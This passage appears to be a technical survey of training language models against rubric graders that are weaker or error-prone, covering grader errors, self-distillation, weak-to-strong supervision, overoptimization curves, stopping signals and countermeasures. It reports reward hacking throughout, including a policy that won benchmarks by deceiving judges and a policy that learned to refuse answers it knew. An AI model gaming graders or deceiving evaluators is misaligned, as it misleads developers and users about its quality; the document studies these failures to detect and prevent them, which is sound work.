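In one set of 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the Qwen judge, on a strict setting, rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama declined to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, although none of them had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states.

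The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict setting accepted only answers above 0.98, so the rejection came from the threshold rather than a gap in the judge's knowledge. Llama could also still recall most of the capitals it had refused to name, getting 94% of them right when "I don't know" was blocked.

To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. Twelve yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 12 bits, far too little to teach a model 187 capitals but enough to stop it from giving them.

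The policy also became more extreme than its judges. Across four strict judges, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five did not help, because the judges rejected many of the same answers.

The form of an answer also carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance divided each grader error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.01 for arbitrary credit to wrong answers, 0.67 for credit to long answers, and 0.77–0.87 for rejections of recognisable kinds of question. A change of form can also help a model use knowledge it already has. After training with one judge, Llama answered one data set in full sentences and correctly answered about a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

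The own-vote grader gives the clearest evidence of elicitation. It rewarded the policy for giving an answer that at least 20 of 32 samples drawn from it before training agreed on, and for declining when there was no such answer. Training with this grader produced almost the same average score as training with the answer key, and the policies refused only about one in ten of the former-state capitals. The threshold needs some checking against correct answers, because on one data set Qwen was often confidently wrong and scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key.

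If the same pattern holds for long answers, which Yue and Vance leave open, a rubric's general requirements, such as stating uncertainty, should carry over to new questions better than the specific doses it lists. A systematic grader error could also do more harm than its share of the training data suggests. For example, a grader that rejected most correct advice on doses for children might teach the policy to stop giving such doses. Before training, a practitioner can look for such errors by having the grader score answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and that experts have checked, then counting rejections by type of patient and question.

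### Learning from the rubric without a grader

If the rubric supplies most of the useful information, a policy might learn from it with no grader at all. Rezaei and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the policy act as a teacher. The policy writes one answer after seeing only the question. The copy sees the question, the rubric and the policy's answer so far, and at every position it computes a probability for each possible next token. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's by reducing

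$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the policy, $\pi_T$ is the copy, $q$ is the question, $R$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and $T$ is the answer's length. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the policy has just recommended paracetamol, a copy that can see the rubric gives more probability to a continuation about warfarin, and the policy learns to do the same. This method is called self-distillation.

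The group trained four Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. On average, self-distillation raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, and needed about a million grading calls for the medical questions alone. The gaps between the two methods are too small to favor either one, because most configurations had only one run.

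Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, used the same idea with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded answers during GRPO training and also scored the final answers, which should have favoured GRPO. The table gives scores on 2,500 held-out questions, using the best of four variants for each kind of self-distillation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
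|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.269 | 0.141 |
| GRPO | 0.193 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| Self-distillation, copy sees the rubric | 0.215 | 0.347 | 0.213 |
| Self-distillation, copy sees a reference answer | 0.172 | 0.274 | 0.134 |

Even the weakest of the four rubric variants beat GRPO on every model. But GRPO did unusually badly here, perhaps because there were only 2,000 training questions. When Rezaei's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on over 12,000 questions, GRPO raised its HealthBench score from 23.5% to 32.9%, while self-distillation reached 30.1%.

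The self-distilled policies learned only from the rubric and a copy of themselves, so gains as large as those GRPO made with GPT-4o-mini do not require knowledge from the grader. Policies with equal total scores could still have learned different things, and a better grader sometimes produces larger gains. With the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B to 39.2 on science questions, compared with 35.9 for self-distillation. The two methods were level on medical questions. The stronger grader may have passed on knowledge or may just have ranked the answers more accurately, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

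The same experiments suggest how much of a rubric's content carries over to new questions. Putting the rubric in the prompt raised the untrained models' scores by 31 to 46 points. After self-distillation, the models kept about 20% of that improvement in medicine and 11% in science without the rubric in the prompt. These percentages are rough because the untrained models' scores differed between the two comparisons. The rest of the improvement probably came largely from details specific to one question, such as a dose, which a model can copy from the rubric but not use elsewhere.

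The policy seems to learn from the grader mainly to cover more in its answers. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Self-distillation raised the number of claims per answer from 15.8 to 25.8, and the share of false claims from 30.5% to 35.1%. GRPO increased both by more. Neither method taught the policy the facts needed to support the extra claims.

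### Learning from a weaker model's labels

An older line of research, introduced by Collin Burns and colleagues in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), uses a weak model supervising a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weak model learns a task from correct labels, then labels new examples, and the stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will use what it already knows about the task instead of reproducing the weak model's mistakes.

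Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels cost it nothing.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. On HelpSteer3, a data set about helpfulness, the student was 1.71 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor, and the PGR was 32.23%, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 1.71 / 0.3223, or about 5.3 points. If the supervisor had been right 70% of the time, the student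 would have scored 71.7% and the ceiling 75.3%.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes meaningless when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. For one pair of Qwen models, the gap was only about 0.08 points, so a gain of 0.82 points gave a PGR of around 1,000%.

Le and colleagues then tested the students on data sets with different questions and different ways of collecting preferences. A student trained on UltraFeedback, another set about helpfulness, beat its supervisor by 1.74 points on that set but by only 0.60 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, while the HelpSteer3 student's lead grew to 4.80 points on UltraFeedback. On average, the students were 1.0 point below the ceiling on their own data set and 6.4 below it on the others. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, so most of the gap would have occurred with human labels too.

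Students usually did better on unfamiliar data when training also penalised changes to the strong model's original internal representations. With this penalty, the UltraFeedback student's lead on Anthropic's data rose from 0.60 to 4.41 points. This fits elicitation, since the student benefits from keeping more of its original representations. Even with the penalty, one Qwen student ended up 2.6 points below its supervisor on unfamiliar data.

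### Imitation and selection

A student that imitates a weak supervisor is trained to match the supervisor's answer on every example, including the wrong ones, so it can surpass the supervisor only by failing to match some of those answers. A weak grader scores the policy's answers but doesn't supply answers to imitate. Its inability to write a good answer therefore does no direct harm, but its ranking errors do.

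Feng and colleagues compared imitation with something closer to selection, using competition mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on the AIME 2024 exam through reinforcement learning. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 56.7%. Training it to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%. The researchers then rewarded the student only for the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher:

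$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

With this reward, the student's score rose to 63.1%. Suppose reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's chance of checking a step from 2% to 6%, and the student already checked it 20% of the time. Imitating the teacher would lower the student's rate to 6%. The reward instead favours checking by a factor of three, matching the teacher's increase, and would raise the student's rate to about 44% if the penalty for drift has a weight of 1.

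This result shows that a weak model can usefully guide a stronger one even if the weak model isn't worth copying. However, the weak model's guidance came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a rubric grader's judgments may be much less reliable.

Imitation also did poorly when the information came from a rubric. Bablani and colleagues had each model write answers with the rubric in view, then trained it to reproduce them without the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.169, its score before training, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.269 to 0.226. Llama improved to 0.176, but it reached 0.213 with self-distillation. Self-distillation stopped working on Qwen2.5-7B when the training answers came from the copy instead of the policy. The rubric seems to help most when it corrects what the policy itself writes.

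### Criticism from a weaker model

A weak model can also write criticism instead of giving scores. A comment such as "check the patient's kidney function" conveys much more than a score, and the critic can make it without knowing the right dose. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model revised its answers in response to criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter one. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, the share of tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts rose from 77.8% to 90.8%.

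Much of that gain may come from the chance to revise. The share was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately picked the most harmful critiques, but they did not test revision without a critique. The critiques seem to have mattered more on very hard science questions, where the share was 83.8% without revision, 90.4% with ordinary critiques and 83.3% with the most harmful ones.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had seen a critique, using the same kind of self-distillation as the rubric studies. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a different pair of models improved from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints, but to only 39.3% at the last. Training used only the weak critic's critiques that led to a correct revised answer, so it depended on a check against the truth as well as on the critic. In medicine,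 that check would need an expert or a trusted grader.

### Tracing the source of a gain

A practitioner can check for elicitation by drawing 32 answers to each held-out question from the untrained policy and recording which criteria each answer meets. Gains on criteria that some of these answers met are probably elicitation. If the trained policy regularly meets a criterion that none of them met, it may have learned something new. A single question gives only weak evidence of this, because a criterion that the untrained policy meets in 5% of its answers will be missed by all 32 about a fifth of the time.

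Training again with the same rubric and a different grader helps to separate the rubric's contribution from the grader's. Self-distillation is a version of this test that takes little compute, since it uses no grader. To see whether the policy has learned facts from the rubric, the practitioner can sort the held-out criteria into those that name a specific fact and those that describe a general habit, then compare the gains. The held-out questions must not share answers with the training set, or memorised facts will look like general improvement. In one of Yue and Vance's data sets, 324 of the 750 test questions had the same answer as a training question or very similar wording, so they also checked key results without those questions.

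## Recognising when reward rises but quality does not

Training reward is a poor guide to when a policy has stopped improving. In all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, but in the two runs with a weak grader, scores from a panel of stronger models peaked about halfway through. Grader errors don't always cause this divergence. Some give the policy something to exploit, but others only slow learning.

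### Errors that only slow learning

Suppose a grader credits an unmet criterion with probability $FP$ and rejects a met one with probability $FN$, however the answer is written. If $q$ is the chance that an answer truly meets the criterion, its expected credit is

$$q(1 - FN) + (1 - q)FP = FP + q(1 - FP - FN)$$

The standalone $FP$ term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The factor $1 - FP - FN$ scales down the real differences between answers. As long as this factor is positive, an answer that is more likely to meet the criterion earns more credit on average, so errors of this kind don't limit how good the policy can become.

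Mahmoud's group tested candidate graders on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, using the panel's majority verdict as the standard. They reported errors as shares of all verdicts, so converting these to probabilities requires an assumption about what share of the criteria the answers truly met. I assume 30%, which should be safe because the untrained policy met about 29% of the rubric weight. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of the medical verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 6.8%, so $FP$ is 10.3/70 and $FN$ is 6.8/30.

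| Grader | $FP$ (medicine) | $FN$ (medicine) | Factor (medicine) | Factor (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

When an answer fails to meet a medical criterion, Qwen3-30B-A3B marks it as met more than half the time. Even so, a policy that went from meeting 30% of the criteria to meeting 40% would raise its average reward from 0.66 to 0.70. GRPO magnifies this small difference, along with the random errors in the verdicts. This makes updates noisier, which more answers per question or more training steps can offset. This may partly explain why a lenient Qwen3 grader of the same size could still train a policy to write better research plans.

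### Errors that the policy can exploit

Real error rates depend on how an answer is written. A policy can therefore raise its expected credit by meeting more criteria, or by writing in a way that makes wrong credit more likely. For small changes,

$$\Delta\text{credit} \approx (1 - FP - FN)\,\Delta q + (1 - q)\,\Delta FP - q\,\Delta FN$$

When GPT-4o-mini grades answers in medicine and 30% of the criteria are met, a policy that truly meets one more criterion in a hundred raises its expected credit by 0.63 points. Raising the rate of wrong credit by one point increases expected credit by 0.70 points. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the figures are 0.82 and 0.70. The weaker grader therefore rewards a one-point rise in wrong credit slightly more than a one-point rise in criteria met, and the training reward doesn't distinguish between them. Which of the two a policy learns also depends on which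 is easier.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected.

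With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may be an artefact, because verdicts on borderline criteria flip by chance between checks, and these flips make up more of the new credits once real gains become rare. But whatever the cause, the reward no longer measures improvement if two in three new credits are wrong.

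HealthBench, which the runs did not train on, gave a similar picture for the two medical policies:

| Training step | Grader: GPT-4o-mini | Grader: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. This 1.5-point drop in a single run would not be convincing alone, but the panel's score for the policy also fell, from a peak of 0.379 to 0.360 at step 450. By step 200, the policy had still achieved about three quarters of the best gain under GPT-OSS-120B, so a cheap grader with a good stopping rule could be a reasonable choice.

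The panel grades more accurately than GPT-4o-mini, but perhaps no more accurately than GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel models had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B had about 80, and GPT-4o-mini had 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini differed by only four to six points on these fixed answers, yet the training runs that used them turned out very differently.

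More capable policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud's group trained 14B and 32B policies against GPT-4o-mini, these policies earned higher panel scores than the 7B policy, but the share of new credits that were wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A language model sorted the grader's 53,447 wrong credits into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer might recommend paracetamol but omit the daily limit that the same criterion asks for. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer only implied, which is the fault that Fan and Yoon's deletion test is meant to detect. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something related but different, such as a general remark about drug interactions in place of a warning about bleeding.

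GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also hardly changed during training, so the policies were causing more errors of the kinds present at the start rather than discovering new kinds. A practitioner can therefore look for the likely exploits before training begins. The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that contained only one part of a criterion of the form "A and B". The grading instructions already required every part, so splitting such criteria is probably a better remedy than stricter instructions, although Mahmoud's group did not test it.

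### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Researchers knew this rise and fall before rubric training existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it with reward models. One fixed reward model stood in for human judgment, and the policies trained against other reward models that had learned from its preferences. During reinforcement learning, the score from the fixed model followed the curve

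$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, quality peaks at a distance of about 7.4 and is back at its starting level at about 20.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the score a policy would reach. Larger policies did better overall but peaked at about the same distance, much like the larger policies Mahmoud's group trained. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that this work did not establish a law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

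In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the fall in quality to errors in scoring the best answers. They start from the formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. As the penalty $\beta$ shrinks, the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest scores, and mistakes in scoring other answers stop mattering.

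To make this precise, let an answer's quality be its percentile among the original policy's answers, and suppose the grader gives out the same range of scores but puts some answers in the wrong order. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that the grader scores $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The original policy averages 0.5. Working out the integral for light, moderate and heavy training gives:

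| Grader | $\beta$ = 0.3 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 30% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the best 30% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Confusing bad answers with terrible ones does almost no harm, but a grader that confuses excellent answers with very good ones looks fine under light training and makes the policy worse as training continues. A grader that completely reverses the order of excellent and very good answers is an extreme case, but it shows why accuracy averaged over all answers can be misleading.

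Rubrics seem to separate strong answers poorly. Zhang's group had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the question alone, then checked how often the answer GPT-4.1 preferred got the higher rubric score. It did in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as failures, so the lower figure doesn't mean the scores were worse than chance, though ties don't help the policy.

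The researchers then refined the rubrics by having GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers and add a criterion that distinguished them. For one patient with serious symptoms, the new criterion required a call for urgent imaging, which only one of the two answers included. Refining the rubrics with four pairs from a varied pool of strong answers raised accuracy on the strong pairs to 47.9%. A policy trained on the refined medical rubrics scored 35.1% on HealthBench, compared with 30.0% for one trained on the original rubrics, and it began to decline much later.

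GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the pairs, so the HealthBench result is the more independent evidence. The grader was GPT-4.1-mini throughout, and better criteria still raised the ceiling, so at least part of the limit came from the rubric.

### Grader ability or the gap to the policy

Someone with no stronger grader needs to know whether the danger comes from the grader's own weakness or from the policy catching up with the grader. Wang tested these two explanations against each other in the experiments on school mathematics, measuring how many wrong answers a judge came to accept out of those it would have rejected at first.

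A larger gap between judge and policy does not seem to keep the judge reliable for longer. One comparison paired a 0.5-billion-parameter (0.5B) policy with a 3B judge, and a 1.5B policy with a 7B judge. The first pair had the larger gap in both relative size and skill, but its judge reached the point of accepting half of the wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison had a similar result.

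Larger judges within a model family were harder to fool, but the family mattered too. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen models ended up accepting 37% of such answers from the 0.5B policy, Llama models 67% and OLMo models 85%. Parameter count is therefore a poor basis for choosing between graders from different developers.

Only one judge was smaller than its policy (0.6B versus 1.5B parameters). It failed about as early as a 1.5B judge did, and both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. But the small judge could solve the problems about as well as the policy, so we can learn little from this result about graders that are much less capable than their policies. Wang could not statistically separate the two explanations for either the speed or the depth of the failure.

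These judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on a whole solution, without a rubric or any written reasoning, so the percentages would not apply to medical training. The mistakes they accepted looked ordinary, and that may well be true there too. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

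More accurate verdicts can't help with faults that the rubric doesn't mention. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

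| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

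Some of the gains came from criteria that are easy to meet. Answers met 25.6% of the criteria for safety disclaimers before training and 60.4% after, while the share met for specific factual statements rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. A policy can add "consult a doctor" to almost any medical answer, but the facts it needs vary from question to question. This fits the earlier evidence that policies pick up general habits more readily than facts.

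How strongly judges prefer the untrained policy depends a lot on their instructions. The judging prompt said that a response listing many items with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) judged several trained policies with this prompt and with another group's. One policy beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts under the first judging prompt and 88.6% under the second. The paper gives no figures under the second for a policy trained with an ordinary rubric reward, so it is hard to say how such a policy would fare.

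On HealthBench questions, the overall rating in the Mahmoud study fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The evidence that rubric training makes answers longer and less precise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse overall. Having clinicians compare the answers would be more informative than using another panel of models.

### Signals for stopping

The most direct signal is a reference grader's score on a fixed set of held-out questions. If that score stays flat over several checks while the training reward climbs, the extra reward is probably coming from grading errors. But each check takes a lot of grading. The rubrics that Mahmoud's group analysed average about 26 criteria, so a panel of three models must make about 23,000 verdicts to grade 300 answers at each checkpoint.

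The same group proposes a signal that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compare how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, R)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $R$ is the rubric, $y$ is an answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. If the average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric in its prompt. It is time to stop training when the gap no longer shrinks or starts to widen.

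The method works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In medicine, the panel gave them 0.75 even before training, compared with 0.25 for ordinary answers, and their score stayed at or above that level throughout training. A policy that learns to earn credit with vague hints presumably becomes no more likely to write these fuller answers, so the gap stops closing even though the reward rises.

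In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best checkpoint. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Training for too long therefore did limited harm by this measure, but it also wasted half of the compute in some runs.

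The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. In the strong medical run, it kept closing while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained policy. It would also stop being a useful signal in the self-distillation methods described earlier, because they train the policy to close a very similar gap. Each configuration had a single run, and the results here include no test of the signal by another group, so it makes sense to confirm a suggested stopping point with a reference grader.

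Answer length is easy to track, but it is an ambiguous sign because it can also grow while quality improves. In medicine, answers grew 4.1-fold under the weak grader and 2.8-fold under the strong one. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving on HealthBench for most of that time. Growing length is therefore a reason to read some answers before deciding whether to stop training.

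Evaluating a policy only on randomly sampled answers can also give a false impression of improvement. In two of Wang's runs, the accuracy of sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points in 50 training steps. When the policy always chose its most probable next token, accuracy changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither clearly different from zero. Training had made the policy less random without making it detectably better at mathematics. The same thing happened when the reward was based on the true answers, so it is not a sign of reward hacking.

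### When stronger judges are fooled too

A rising reference score isn't proof of quality either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores, then used them to grade policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests. Some graders gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

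Every policy trained with a non-reasoning grader eventually showed reward hacking. The training grader's scores rose towards the maximum of 9, while those from GPT-OSS-120B fell. A larger grader raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning graders, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising too. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, trained with a 4B reasoning grader, also did well on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This result placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

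When the researchers read the policy's answers, they found that it had earned these scores largely by deceiving the judges. Its benchmark scores placed the 8B policy far above its 4B grader and several leading models, but users would have been better off with the original model. The policy deceived GPT-4.1 even though GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so using a judge from outside the training loop does not guarantee reliable scores. Reading even a few dozen answers would have exposed the problem.

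Liu's group also tested whether rubrics could fix a non-reasoning grader. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each request, and a 14B grader used the rubrics both during its own training and while training the policy. The table shows how closely this grader and several others agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Grader | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policy |
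|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell during training |
| 8B, with reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, with reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, with reasoning but no examples of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell during training |

The grader with the best agreement on fixed answers was among those that failed, and two graders less than a point apart led to opposite results. Similarly, Xie and colleagues' most accurate probe trained the worst policy. Agreement is worth measuring to rule out bad graders, but it can't rank good ones. Much of the success in the table comes from deception, so a high score there doesn't identify a good grader either.

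A model wrote these rubrics after seeing only the request and some general rules, and the grader still gave one overall score. A rubric that lists specific medical facts, each graded separately, could be harder to exploit, as the steady error rate under GPT-OSS-120B suggests.

### Countermeasures

Using a better grader is the best-supported remedy. In the Mahmoud study, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B removed most of the wrongly awarded credit and reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Longer reasoning by the grader also helps, at least by the reference grader's scores. Liu's group trained 8B graders to reason for about 43, 200 or 980 tokens, and the policies trained with the 43-token grader showed the most reward hacking.

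A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model is easy to try, but there is little evidence that it helps. Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain in true score at a given distance from the original model, and Liu and colleagues found that the penalty did not prevent reward hacking. It may only slow the policy's movement along the same curve, in which case stopping training early would have the same effect with less compute.

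Changing the rubric during training can delay the decline, as adding criteria one at a time did for fiction writing. Adding general warnings to the rubric seems to help much less. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical data with several rewards, using a newer grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used GPT-5.4 to measure how much of the rubric the answers covered and how often it preferred them to the untrained model's answers.

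| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Preferred to untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| With general criteria for accuracy and necessity | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| With more weight on criteria about faults | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| With new criteria at every step | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
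| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The last reward, FORK, is the group's own method. It uses the ordinary rubric score as a measure of coverage and adds a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, the grader matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, which is split among the sentences that address it, so if an answer repeats a warning five times, each of those sentences gets only a fifth of a point. The grader then sets the threshold a sentence must reach to count as necessary, and separately checks whether the sentence is true.

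The reward is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and coverage $C$:

$$F = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

Suppose an answer covers 80% of the rubric in ten sentences, four of which are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.4 and its reward is 0.53. If the policy cuts five of the useless sentences and keeps the coverage, precision and reward both rise to 0.8. Under an ordinary rubric reward, the two versions would score the same.

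FORK's coverage was about three points lower than the ordinary reward's, and its answers were less than half as long. On HealthBench, the two policies covered almost the same share of the criteria (25.2% and 25.9%), but GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's answers over the untrained model's in 74.1% of comparisons, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary reward. In science, a version that gave more weight to coverage raised the preference rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

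The main comparisons used the judging prompt that favours short, accurate answers, which FORK also rewards. FORK's medical result held up under the other prompt, at 84.8%, but several simpler ways of measuring precision did about as well there. The results therefore support rewarding precision in some form more strongly than they support this particular formula.

Measuring precision also makes the score depend on the grader's own knowledge, a dependence that rubrics were supposed to reduce. To decide whether a sentence is true, the grader often has to judge a claim that no criterion mentions. On a small sample of medical answers, its judgments of factual correctness had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority view of three frontier models. If the policy and grader have learned the same false claim about a drug, the grader can still accept a sentence that repeats it.

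## Testing the claim that a policy has surpassed its grader

Suppose a developer has trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and wants to claim that the policy now writes better medical answers than GPT-4o-mini. Neither a rising training reward nor a win over the untrained policy supports this claim. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), most human annotators preferred the trained policy's answer on 50.7% of prompts and the untrained policy's on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. The policy had clearly improved, but its grader might still write better answers.

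The developer therefore has to compare the policy's answers directly with GPT-4o-mini's. Fixing the prompts, checkpoint, evaluators and main measure in advance helps, because someone who chooses them after seeing the results can usually find a combination in which the policy wins.

### Getting answers from the grader model

GPT-4o-mini should answer the same held-out prompts as the policy, with normal instructions and the same limits on reasoning and output length. If it keeps the terse instructions it had as a grader, the policy may win only because GPT-4o-mini had a worse set-up.

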